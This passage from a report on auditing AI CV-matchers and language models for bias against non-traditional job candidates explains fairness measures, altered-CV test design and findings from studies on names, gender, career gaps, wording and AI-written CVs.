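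Bone and colleagues gave every candidate a bachelor's degree and used short profiles instead of full CVs, so the study does not show how often language models exclude people like B. Researchers could use the same method to find out by adding profiles without degrees or with military experience. A single employer can't calculate this measure from its own records, but it can run the same CVs through several matchers before choosing one.

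### When measures conflict

A ranking can pass one fairness test and fail another. By the company's count of qualified applicants, the shortlist of 15 conventional and five non-traditional candidates satisfies equal opportunity but has an impact ratio of 0.5. To raise the ratio to 1, the employer could shortlist 12 conventional and eight non-traditional candidates, all qualified. It would then select 40% of the qualified conventional applicants (12 of 30) and 80% of the qualified non-traditional applicants (8 of 10), which violates equal opportunity.

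But if the independent reviewers are right and 20 non-traditional applicants are qualified, the new shortlist satisfies both measures: it includes 40% of the qualified applicants in each group, and the impact ratio is 1. An examiner should therefore check whether an apparent conflict between two goals comes from the labels before accepting it.

Equal exposure and exposure in proportion to relevance conflict for the same reason. Singh and Joachims point out that equal exposure would require the same ranking even if the women's relevance scores in their example were only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. But when relevance is nearly equal, equalizing exposure reduces the ranking's usefulness very little. In a version of the example with slightly different scores, it lowered a standard measure of usefulness from 3.819 to 3.803, or about 0.4%.

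None of these group measures guarantees that the right individuals benefit. An employer could reach an impact ratio of 1 by shortlisting the weakest non-traditional applicants and leaving B at the bottom.

### Choosing by purpose

The best choice depends on the decision the examiner has to inform.

| Purpose | Measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| See who gets through to a recruiter | Impact ratio for each job | Use the real cut-off and count people removed by filters |
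| See who appears on the first screen | Skew in the top k | Fix k and the desired share in advance |
| Compare two versions of a matcher | Exposure ratio | Use the same candidates and realistic attention weights |
| Find out whether able people are missing out | Equal opportunity | Get judgements of ability that don't depend on past hiring |
| See whether an edit to a CV changes the list | Rank-biased overlap | Also report how far the edited CV moved |
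| See whether the same people lose everywhere | Repeated rejection or exclusion rate | Allow for real differences in ability |

For software that suggests occupations to workers, Gender Segregation Risk, or the equivalent for education, is more suitable than any of these.

An examiner with little money should start with the impact ratio for each job, because it needs no new judgements about candidates. They can then pay for an independent review of the jobs with the largest gaps, which can show whether the gap reflects qualifications or the ranking passes over able people. NDKL is the easiest measure to leave out, since skew at two or three values of k gives much the same information and also shows which group is behind.

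The examiner should write down the groups, cut-offs and target shares before calculating anything. If B counts as non-traditional in one report and as a veteran with relevant experience in the next, the ratio can improve without any change in the ranking.

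## Testing a matcher with altered CVs

A low impact ratio shows that a group does badly, but not whether the software is at fault or the applicants have weaker qualifications. An altered-CV test can separate these explanations. The examiner changes one feature of a CV, runs both versions through the matcher and compares their ranks. If nothing else differs, that feature must account for any difference in rank beyond the matcher's usual variation.

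Economists have used the same design on employers for decades. They send out fictitious applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. Software is easier to test because an examiner can run thousands of CVs through it and see each candidate's exact rank, rather than only whether an employer replied.

### Choosing vacancies and base CVs

The vacancies should be for jobs the employer actually fills, with several for each occupation, because the result for one advert may depend on its wording. The base CVs, which the examiner will alter, should include many that rank close to the cut-off. A fall from 300th to 320th is evidence of how the matcher scores CVs, but no recruiter would have read the CV at either rank.

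Some base CVs should be clearly unsuitable for the job. A test that uses only suitable candidates would miss a matcher that favours unsuitable people because of their name or age. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure developed at ManpowerGroup that includes both suitable and unsuitable candidates.

In this procedure, a language model writes base CVs without personal details and then adds the details. This is quick, but the model may also change the qualifications by accident. Yashwant and colleagues check for this by measuring how much the CV's cosine similarity to the vacancy changes. But they also use this change to measure bias, so a large change could mean either that the language model altered the qualifications or that the matcher is biased. Comparing the CVs line by line before and after the details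 are added is safer.

Their worked example also shows why each version should change only one thing. The standard version describes a young man without a disability, and one altered version describes an older woman with a disability. That alteration moved candidates by 5.3 places on average, more than any of the other eight, but nobody can tell whether age, gender or disability was responsible. (The data are illustrative, so the figure says nothing about a real matcher.)

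### Changing one feature

Names are the easiest feature to change. A name has no bearing on whether someone can do the job, so a fair matcher should rank "Emily" and "Lakisha" the same if their CVs are otherwise identical. But a name can suggest age, class or nationality as well as race and gender, so an examiner should use many names for each group.

Changing a candidate's gender in a CV is harder in some languages because it affects more than the name. In French, "coordinateur" becomes "coordinatrice", and adjectives change too. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) created 669 "twin" profiles in five languages that differ from the originals only in gendered wording. They found disparities in languages with grammatical gender, and embedding models of similar size differed markedly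 in how much the gendered wording affected their results.

A degree is different because its holder may have learned something useful. If the examiner deletes the degree from candidate A's CV, the two versions may describe people of unequal ability. The deletion also shortens the CV, removes words that may appear in the vacancy and leaves three or four years unexplained.

Employment gaps have a further problem, which is arithmetic:

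years since first job = years worked + years away

To add a four-year break to a CV, the examiner must either remove four years of experience or start the career four years earlier, which makes the candidate look older. No single pair of CVs can avoid both problems, so the examiner has to choose one and use extra versions to check its effect.

### A test pair for candidate C

The following two versions of candidate C's CV test how a matcher treats a career break to care for a relative. The vacancy is for a logistics coordinator, the date is December 2026, and both versions show ten years of experience.

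| Part of the CV | Version 1: no break | Version 2: care break |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Logistics coordinator with ten years' experience in transport and stock control | Same |
| January 2023 to present | Covered by the coordinator job | Career break: full-time care for a relative |
| Logistics coordinator, food wholesaler | January 2021 to present | January 2017 to December 2022 |
| Duties as coordinator | Booked 40 deliveries a day, checked stock weekly, chased late loads | Same |
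| Transport administrator, parcel company | January 2017 to December 2020 | January 2013 to December 2016 |
| Education | Secondary school, no dates | Same |

Both versions list six years as a coordinator and four as an administrator. But in version 2 the career starts four years earlier and the most recent logistics work ended four years ago. If version 2 ranks lower, the matcher could be responding to the break, to the candidate's apparent age or to out-of-date experience.

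Two more versions help to separate these. Version 3 has the same dates as version 2, but C spent the last four years as a school receptionist. If version 3 ranks well above version 2, the matcher penalises being out of work. Version 4 moves the break to 2017–2020, between the two logistics jobs, so that C's current job is the same as in version 1. If version 4 ranks almost as high as version 1, the matcher probably favours recent experience and gives little weight to age or an old break.

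An employer may have good reason to prefer recent experience, for example if customs rules have changed since 2022. The test shows whether the matcher penalizes older experience and by how much, but people who know the job need to judge whether the penalty is justified.

### Getting experts to judge two careers

The test is harder when the whole work history changes, as it does between candidate A, with the supply-chain degree, and candidate B, the former quartermaster. Because their CVs have so little in common, the examiner needs evidence that the two are equally suitable before treating a difference in rank as bias, and that evidence cannot come from the matcher's own scores.

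People who know both army supply and civilian logistics should score each CV against the job's actual tasks, working independently and without seeing how the matcher ranked anyone. One or two raters are not enough, because even experienced people disagree. When Jouanneau and colleagues had three people score the fit between 80 freelance projects and profiles on a six-level scale, pairs of raters were within one level of each other 86% of the time, and they agreed on whether the person was relevant at all in only 81% of cases.

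Recruiters also differ in what they look for. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six HR professionals to choose between pairs of summaries of the same CV. Four preferred summaries with numbers, and one preferred summaries without them. Three slightly favoured an emphasis on individual achievements, while another strongly disliked it.

To show that two careers are equally suitable, the examiner should set a margin in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the difference in their scores to fall inside it. Finding no significant difference is not enough, since a very small panel would almost never find one. Suppose the margin is half a point on a ten-point scale, and B scores 0.2 points below A on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the raters' differences. With ten raters, the usual 90% confidence interval runs from -0.66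 to 0.26. B could be more than half a point worse, so the panel has not shown that the two are equally suitable. With 30 raters and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval runs from -0.45 to 0.05, which is inside the margin, so the panel has shown it.

Finding 30 such raters for every pair is unrealistic. It is cheaper to have a few raters score many pairs and then test the average difference. This can show that the military CVs as a group are as good as the civilian ones.

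The test can still be useful if the raters think one career is somewhat weaker. The examiner can also show the raters and the matcher a CV with less experience. Suppose the raters mark C down for the break about as much as for six months' less experience, but the matcher lowers C's rank as much as for four years' less. The matcher is then penalising the break far more than the raters think it should.

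### Harmless changes as a control

Almost any edit to a CV can change its rank. To find out how much of a change in rank comes from the feature under test, the examiner needs to know how much ranks change after edits that alter nothing important.

One control is to run the same CV again. A plain embedding model usually gives the same result each time, but a system that uses a language model to parse or rerank CVs may not. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which choose between fixed answers without writing text. Each model scored 572 real CVs for jobs in 11 occupations. The researchers reran the original CVs seven times, then added one line to each CV giving a name or stating a gender, ethnicity or region of origin.

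| Model | Top-five places that changed on a rerun | Top-five CVs that dropped out after the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |

GPT-6 Luna changed nearly 30% of its top five when rerun on identical CVs, and up to half when a single line about identity was added. Without the reruns, the second figure would look like serious bias. Ul Haq and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of identity on either GPT model's scores, but warn that this much instability could hide a real effect.

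Reruns alone are not a sufficient control. Laya gave identical results every time, yet adding a line moved nearly all candidates down by a place or two, including those with male or White names. It was probably reacting to the extra line as much as to what the line said. (Laya was also barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.) A second control should therefore add an irrelevant line of similar length in the same place. For C's CV, that could be "References available on request from both previous employers."

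The same problem can arise with other kinds of output. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a language model recommended five jobs for each CV. Two lists from exactly the same prompt shared only about 52% of their distinct job titles. The lists for male and female versions shared about 53% on average, so their low overlap is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

### Running the full system

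The examiner should put each altered CV into the original pool in place of the unaltered version and leave the other CVs unchanged, as Ul Haq and colleagues did. Yashwant and colleagues instead ranked each altered CV only against other CVs with the same alteration, which can hide a penalty. If a care break lowers every score by 0.05 and all the candidates in the pool have one, nobody's rank changes. In a real pool, where most people have no break, a candidate with one would fall in the ranking.

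The test has to include every stage, from parsing to the final list, and record the rank after each one. The following results for C are invented.

| Stage | No break | Care break | Irrelevant line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by embedding | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Rank by keywords | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Filter: logistics work in the past two years | Passes | Removed | Passes |
| Final rank with the filter switched off | 12 | 41 | 14 |

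The filter removes C, and if the employer dropped the filter, the reranker would still put C too low for a shortlist of 20, so each needs its own fix. An examiner who tested only the embedding model would miss both problems and conclude that the break hardly matters.

One candidate proves little, so the examiner repeats the test on many base CVs. Suppose 200 of them make the shortlist when unaltered. Adding a care break knocks out 54, and adding an irrelevant line knocks out 30. The break therefore costs an extra 24 people their place, or 12% of the 200. Of those who dropped out, 14 did so in both cases, 40 only with the break and 16 only with the irrelevant line. The 14 do not help to distinguish the two edits, so the usual test for paired results, McNemar's test, compares the other two numbers:

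z = (40 - 16) / √(40 + 16) = 3.2

This is well above 1.96, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

The examiner should also count CVs that move onto the shortlist. CVs that start on it can only stay or leave, so counting only those would make even random changes look like exclusion.

Finally, the examiner should decide in advance how much change in the results is acceptable. Yashwant and colleagues also recommend this, but their limit is generous. A matcher passes if at least 80% of the shortlist stays the same, so one in five shortlisted candidates could lose their place because of a trait that should make no difference.

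### Wilson and Caliskan's name test

The best-known test of this kind on embedding models is Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). It used 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations: chief executives, marketing and sales managers, other managers, HR workers, accountants, engineers, secondary school teachers, designers and sales workers.

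The researchers put a first name typical of Black or White men or women at the top of each CV, always with the surname Williams, which is common among both Black and White Americans. They then used three embedding models, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, to compare the CVs with the job descriptions. For each job description, they selected the 10% of CVs with the highest cosine similarity. Since every CV appeared equally often under each group's names, an unbiased model should have selected CVs from each group equally often.

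With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for race and 27 for gender. CVs with White names were preferred in 85.1% of the race tests, and CVs with Black names in 8.6%. CVs with male names were preferred in 51.9% of the gender tests, and CVs with female names in 11.1%. When Wilson and Caliskan compared Black men with White men, CVs with White names were preferred in all 27 tests.

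"Preferred in 85.1% of tests" means that in about 23 of the 27 combinations of model and occupation, the selected CVs included significantly more White names than Black names. It does not mean that a White candidate would beat an equally qualified Black candidate 85% of the time, or that 85% of the selected CVs had White names.

Even a tiny preference could be statistically significant. For accountants, there were 133 CVs, each with 80 names, and 99 job descriptions. Taking the top 10% for each job description gives about 105,000 selections. If a test treats these as independent, a White share of 50.3% is enough for significance. But the selections are not independent, because the same 80 names recur throughout. The three models are also closely related, since all of them derive from the language model Mistral-7B and SFR is a further-trained version of E5. The 27 results are therefore weaker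 evidence than 27 separate studies would be.

The result depended heavily on the choice of names. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations in the United States. When Wilson and Caliskan used White and Black names that were equally common, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

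This suggests that the models were responding partly to how familiar a name was. The first result still matters, because if Black applicants tend to have rarer names, a model that favours common names will harm them. But the cause is different, and the remedy may be too.

The same confusion could affect a test of B's CV. "Quartermaster" is a rarer word than "manager", so the military version might rank lower mainly because of the word's rarity rather than its link to the army. The examiner could include an equally rare civilian title as a comparison.

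Shortening CVs can also change the results. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the CVs down to a name and a job title, White names were preferred in 62.9% of the race tests and Black names in 33.3%. Even more tests showed a preference, but the direction was less consistent. A name makes up a larger share of a short document. By the same logic, if a parser discards half of B's CV, the rest probably has more influence on the score.

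### Bias or brittleness

A small change in similarity can move a candidate many places in the ranking. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, CVs from the right occupation scored only 0.044 higher on average than CVs from other occupations. If 500 candidates are spread evenly over a range of 0.10, a change of 0.005 moves a candidate 25 places.

Seshadri and colleagues tested four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral, on 525 synthetic CVs and 1,175 from the public data site Kaggle. For each job advert, they took the top-ranked CVs, changed the name on one and checked whether it was still on the shortlist. With a shortlist of five, the altered CV dropped out 46% of the time.

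They then tried changes that should not matter: swapping one name for another typical of the same race and gender, mistyping ten characters, or replacing the line breaks with spaces. The table gives average drop-out rates for some of these edits across models and shortlist lengths.

| Edit | Synthetic CVs | Kaggle CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Name typical of another gender | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| Name typical of another race | 31.7% | 25.4% |
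| Spaces instead of line breaks | 28.0% | 15.4% |

Swapping names within the same group had almost as much effect as swapping them between groups. The models were generally less sensitive to typing errors and spacing than to names. In one exception, with Mistral's model and a shortlist of five, changing the spacing alone removed 73% of the synthetic CVs from the shortlist.

Most of this movement therefore looks like brittleness, meaning that the ranking reacts to details unrelated to the job or the person's identity. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) gives an even clearer example, from models that compare documents word by word. Every candidate in a pool had the same name, and the researchers replaced it with another name for everyone. No candidate could gain an advantage from the name, but in pools of 50 the top candidate changed 45.5% of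 the time.

Bias shows up in the direction of the changes in rank. If adding a care break to 100 CVs moves 50 up ten places and 50 down ten places, the average movement is ten places but the average loss is zero. If it moves 20 up and 80 down by the same amount, the average movement is still ten places, but the average loss is six. Both matchers are brittle, but the second also appears to be biased against people with a care break, provided that adding an irrelevant line doesn't have the same effect.

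Some of Seshadri and colleagues' results show a clear direction of bias. With Mistral's model and a shortlist of five, changing a male name to a female one pushed 63% of CVs off the shortlist, while changing a female name to a male one pushed off 28%. The other three models reacted more strongly to changes from female to male names. For race, those three reacted more strongly to changes from White to Black names, and Mistral's did the opposite. The results therefore show bias as well as brittleness, but the bias did not always favour the same group.

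When the researchers also added clubs, awards and volunteering to suggest the candidate's identity, changing it from White to Black excluded another 16 percentage points of CVs, compared with three for the reverse change. This result is weaker evidence of bias because a language model wrote different activities for each group. In one example, a Black woman mentored at Black Girls Code while a White woman co-founded a technology club. A matcher could reasonably treat those as different experience.

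A brittle matcher, which reacts to formatting and typing errors, will hurt people with unusual careers more often if they are more likely to use odd layouts or write in a second language. Brittleness also makes bias harder to detect, since a real penalty of five places is easy to miss when harmless edits move people by ten.

### Masculine and feminine CVs at TalentCLEF

More recently, the 2026 TalentCLEF competition compared complete systems. Gasco and colleagues tested for bias with masculine and feminine versions of the same records, changing only names, job titles and other words that mark gender. They compared the two rankings using rank-biased overlap, where 1 means identical.

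The average scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.99, and the organisers' simple baseline scored 0.79. The winning team, classum, had the highest scores for both accuracy and stability, but with different versions of its system.

| System | Accuracy (mean average precision) | Stability (rank-biased overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| classum | 0.714 | 0.990 |
| QTPride | 0.663 | 0.884 |
| bipboopbipboop | 0.653 | 0.873 |
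| Skillberg.app | 0.650 | 0.934 |
| HR_NLP | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| VerbaNex | 0.558 | 0.696 |
| Baseline | 0.383 | 0.785 |

These results show that a matcher can be stable without giving up accuracy, but accuracy doesn't guarantee stability. QTPride ranked second for accuracy but sixth for stability, while HR_NLP ranked eighth for accuracy and third for stability. Among the nine teams besides classum that have both scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and stability is only about 0.3.

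Gasco and colleagues think classum was stable because it extracted each candidate's skills and tasks before ranking, which would have reduced the influence of names and gendered job titles. It also combined many models, so no single model had much effect. None of the top teams reported a component designed specifically to reduce bias. DevoMatcher, which masked demographic details, came fifth for stability with a score of 0.909.

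The baseline scored almost the same in English (0.79) as in Spanish (0.78), even though Spanish marks gender in far more job titles. Much of its instability may therefore come from names or from a general sensitivity to small edits. A comparison score for CVs with a harmless edit would help to settle this, but the organisers' overview doesn't report one.

The organisers warn that high scores show stability under these particular changes, not that a system is fair. For example, a system that reduces each CV to a list of skills could produce the same list whether B's name is male or female, but omit "ran battalion stores" in both cases.

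### Language models choosing between two CVs

Tests of embedding models may not apply to a language model that compares candidates directly. An embedding model scores each CV separately, so changing one candidate's name cannot change another's score. A language model given two CVs together can weigh one against the other, and their order may affect its choice.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (May 2026), Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 29 language models in 177 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidate profiles and made eight versions of each, covering every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled. The CVs had no names and instead stated these traits directly in a short block of text.

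Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates. These were not altered-CV pairs in the strict sense, because the two candidates also had different qualifications. Wang and colleagues separated the effects with a regression:

ln(odds of choosing the first candidate) = β × difference in traits + δ × difference in qualifications + λ × difference in position

β measures the effect of a trait after allowing for qualifications and for the order of the CVs. For women it was 0.119 among the 20 models that developers had trained further as assistants. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, these models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 times to 47 in 100 choices. Wang and colleagues compared the effects with those in field experiments on human employers.

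| Comparison | Assistant models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black against White candidates | 8% more often | 32% less often |
| Disabled against non-disabled candidates | 6% less often | 41% less often |

The effects were much smaller in base models, which lack the further training that turns them into assistants. In ten comparisons between a base model and its assistant version, this training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. It also made the models' output depend far more on qualifications.

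When a CV listed no work experience, the further training added a penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates. This result is more relevant to non-traditional careers, but it does not apply directly to C because C has ten years of experience. It suggests that missing information may harm some groups more than others.

The effects of race and gender run in the opposite direction to Wilson and Caliskan's main result. The results are compatible because the type of model, the task and the way of indicating identity all differ. An assistant model may react differently to "Black or African American" in a labelled block than to the name Latisha at the top of a CV. Ul Haq and colleagues found a small difference of this kind with JEV. Stating that a candidate was Asian rather than White made almost no difference to the score, but Asian names lowered it by 0.11 points out of 100 compared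 with White names.

In a matcher that retrieves with embeddings and reranks with a language model, opposite biases at the two stages would not simply cancel out. The reranker cannot raise a Black candidate whom retrieval has already dropped, and it may give those who get through an advantage they did not need. The examiner should test each stage separately as well as the whole system, and should not assume that a reranker that treats women well will also be fair to someone with C's career break.

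## Evidence on non-traditional education, careers and skill wording

Researchers have tested for bias based on names far more often than for bias based on the features that make a candidate non-traditional. Most tests of colleges, career gaps and wording use language models, so their results may not apply to an embedding matcher. The best field evidence comes from an older keyword-counting algorithm, which benefited non-traditional candidates.

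### Colleges and degrees

Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, had 12 language models rate from 1 to 10 how well CVs fitted vacancies. They started with 400 real pairs of CVs and vacancies, ten from each of 40 occupational groups. Half the pairs were good matches. They then made 80 versions of each pair by changing the candidate's name and college. The colleges were Ivy League universities such as Harvard, historically Black colleges such as Howard, women's colleges such as Wellesley, and lesser-known institutions such as Eastern Michigan University.

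For each occupation, the researchers ran a regression that sets weak effects to zero, and counted any nonzero effect as bias. College effects were more common than gender or race effects. With LLaMA-3.1, college affected the ratings in 40% of occupations, up from 20% with the previous version, while the average effects of gender and race were zero.

The direction of the effects is mixed, and elite colleges do not always have an advantage. Iso and colleagues report average effects for each of the 12 models in three groups of occupations, giving 36 results for each type of college.

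| Compared with Ivy League universities | Higher ratings | Lower ratings | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's colleges | 10 | 19 | 7 |
| Historically Black colleges | 14 | 10 | 12 |

The effects were also small in the models that could do the task, with no average effect above 0.035 points in LLaMA-3, LLaMA-3.1, Yi-1.5, GPT-4-turbo or GPT-4o. The largest effect overall, 0.46 points in favour of historically Black colleges, came from LLaMA-1, which was barely better than chance at telling good matches from bad ones. If the ratings are whole numbers, an average effect of 0.035 points could mean that about one CV in 30 gains or loses a full point. Effects in opposite directions in different occupations can also cancel out in an average.

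The published coefficients don't cover lesser-known colleges, the closest of the four types to a non-traditional education, and every version of each CV kept the degree. The study therefore shows that a college's name can affect a language model's rating, but it can't show what happens to candidate B, the former quartermaster, who has no degree.

An apparent lack of bias can also be misleading. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. A matcher that gives everyone much the same score will treat B and a graduate equally, but it won't help an employer find either of them. Before treating equal scores as a good sign, an examiner should check that the matcher ranks B above someone who has never handled stock.

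### Career gaps and career changes

When asked directly, language models tend to give answers that support candidates with career gaps. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the statement that a candidate with an employment gap "performs as well on the job" as one without. They also tested the opposite statement, because a model that tends to agree with any statement would otherwise seem to support candidates with gaps. Each model answered 720 times across 12 languages. Answers were scored from 2 for strong agreement to -2 for strong disagreement, with the sign reversed for the opposite statement, so a positive average meant support for candidates with gaps.

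All ten averages were positive, from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. Support sometimes differed between opposing statements. Qwen3-235B's answers showed slight disagreement that candidates with gaps perform as well (-0.21), but much firmer disagreement that they perform worse (1.27 after the sign change). Guey and colleagues do not call these answers biased or unbiased, because they know of no published study that establishes how people with gaps perform once hired.

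A student project at the University of Illinois found that a language model gave lower scores to CVs with gaps or keyword stuffing. Moone (2026) reports in *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening* that Shatakshi Bhatnagar and her team wrote 20 job descriptions and five CVs for each: a baseline and versions with different language style, different prestige, an unexplained gap of one or two years, or extra keywords copied from the advert. Language style and prestige had no statistically significant effect on the scores.

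The sample was small, so the results without an effect are only weak evidence that there is none. With 20 pairs of CVs, a test is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the differences. The result for career gaps is more informative, but Moone doesn't report the size of the effect or whether the CVs with gaps listed as much experience as the baseline. The gaps were also unexplained, and a model may treat Candidate C's CV differently because it explains four years away as care for a relative.

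The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Guey and colleagues asked explicitly about the gap as a matter of general principle, so the obvious answer is the tolerant one. When a model scores how well a CV meets a vacancy's requirements, the gap is one detail among many. A model can endorse C in principle and still give a lower score because the most recent logistics job ended four years ago. Age shows a similar mismatch. Nine of the ten models in *BiasLab* leaned towards older workers when asked whom organisations benefit more from hiring, yet Bone and colleagues found that ten open assistant models excluded candidates over 45 more often than those under 35. These two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but an employer should not treat a chatbot's stated views as evidence of how it ranks people.

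An embedding matcher has no stated views to check, and a gap may have little effect on its output. The Illinois result is a good reason to test whether gaps affect a matcher's output, but it doesn't predict the outcome.

Evidence on career changes is thinner still. None of these studies gave a model two equally able people, one of whom had switched fields.

### Wording and layout

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested what happens when a CV changes but the candidate's competence does not. They created 102 fictitious candidates for 17 occupations, using O\*NET to set the requirements, and wrote each candidate's CV in five ways. One was an ordinary CV with bullet points. The other four added redundant wording, turned the bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI tool might, or imitated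 the damage from extracting text from a badly laid-out file with software. An automatic check removed versions that had lost a required fact or gained a skill.

Six language models scored the CVs one at a time. Chen and Xiao then compared candidates in pairs, first with both CVs in the ordinary form and then with both in one of the altered forms. A "flip" means the result changed.

| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Comparisons that flipped |
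|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| BM25 keyword search | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Even the most accurate language model changed nearly three in ten decisions. Some of those changes probably did no harm, since a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified. Chen and Xiao also don't report how often scores changed when they reran an unaltered CV. But they always altered both CVs in a pair in the same way. In a real pool, one candidate may have a polished CV and another a badly laid-out one, which could make the effect larger.

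In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models, damaged layout caused the most flips (47%), followed by AI polish (40%), paragraphs (38%) and redundant wording (25%). Seshadri and colleagues found a similar weakness in embedding models when they changed only the spacing.

Chen and Xiao note that keyword search looks stable here only because the altered CVs kept most of the phrases it was searching for. Their experiment therefore doesn't test B's main problem, army wording that shares few words with the vacancy. Embeddings should handle such wording better than keyword search. Yashwant and colleagues cite earlier work in which rule-based software failed on non-standard phrasing, but they don't measure how much embeddings help any group of candidates.

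The tests of gendered wording by Jouanneau and colleagues and at TalentCLEF provide more direct evidence about embedding matchers, but neither included military wording or dialect.

### Languages and second-language writers

Listing a language on a CV can affect a language model's choice. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) changed only the "Languages" line and compared each altered CV with a neutral one for 98 jobs that required no particular language. Every model tested chose the altered CV at rates that differed among the four groups of languages. The gap between the highest and lowest rates ranged from 0.8 percentage points with Mistral Small to 13.3 with GPT-5 mini.

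*Beyond the Name* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from a different kind of test, which kept the declared languages the same and left cultural clues in the CV text. Language models could often infer a candidate's background from those clues, but any common effect on their scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model gives two nearly identical CVs 80.0 and 80.1 points. If it has to choose one, it can choose the second every time, although a 0.1-point difference would rarely matter among real candidates whose scores vary by 20 points. *Beyond the Name* also warns that forced choices depend heavily on the order of the CVs. The larger figure is therefore a reason for concern about systems that compare candidates directly, but it does not estimate how many people lose an interview.

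Neither study tested CVs written in imperfect English, and the languages a candidate lists don't reliably show how well they write English. A worked example by Yashwant and colleagues comes a little closer to an embedding test. Eight of its nine altered versions added English or Arabic to a French speaker's CV, and the average cosine similarity rose by less than 0.01 in every version. But each of those versions also changed other traits, the data are illustrative, and a language model rewrote every CV in standard English before the software embedded it. That rewriting could help second-language writers if it preserves their meaning.

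### CVs written by AI

A candidate who writes their own CV may be at a disadvantage when a language model screens it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common and had several language models produce their own versions. When the same models screened the CVs, most favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. Preferences between versions written by different AI models were less consistent.

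Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written CVs. If someone with a human-written CV had a 10% chance, an equally qualified candidate who used the employer's model would have about a 12% to 16% chance. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

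This matters for non-traditional candidates if they are less likely to use such tools, which the study did not examine. The tools could also help them. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and others in which algorithmic writing assistance increased hiring, and B could use a language model to put army experience into civilian terms. An embedding matcher might also favour AI-written CVs if employers write their adverts with the same tools, since the phrasing would be similar. However, Xu and colleagues' evidence is for language models acting as judges, not for embedding matchers.

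### Cowgill's field experiment

The strongest evidence that an algorithm can help non-traditional candidates comes from a field experiment in hiring software engineers at a large company. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes how the company trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. The algorithm applied LASSO and support vector machines, two standard statistical methods, to each CV's education, employers, job titles, skills and word counts, and did not use embeddings or a graph.

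During the experiment, the algorithm overrode the human screeners' choices for some randomly chosen applicants. Interviewers didn't know who had chosen each candidate. Candidates selected only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those selected by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

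The algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges, people without a referral, people with no previous work experience and people who had not worked for a competitor. The productivity gains came from these candidates. Cowgill attributes part of the advantage to "soft" skills such as leadership and cultural fit, which many people would expect a recruiter to judge better than software.

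Cowgill's study is better evidence than a simulation because the company interviewed and hired the people the algorithm chose. It also compares the algorithm with what the company would otherwise have done. An algorithm can penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced people if recruiters penalise it more. If the algorithm takes five points off a CV with no previous job and recruiters in effect take off ten, replacing the recruiters with the algorithm would raise these candidates' chances, even though its weights show a penalty. Cowgill found that the weights often had the opposite sign to the algorithm's effect on candidates' chances.

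The results cover only one occupation, one company and one location. The company wanted as many qualified engineers as it could find, so choosing one applicant did not exclude another, as it would on a shortlist of 20. The results for graduates of non-elite colleges also may not apply to people without degrees.

### When past decisions are noisy enough

Cowgill argues that the algorithm worked because human screeners were inconsistent. They tended to reject unusual candidates but sometimes let one through for reasons unrelated to ability, such as mood or who was screening that day. Those decisions worked like small accidental experiments, showing how unusual candidates performed.

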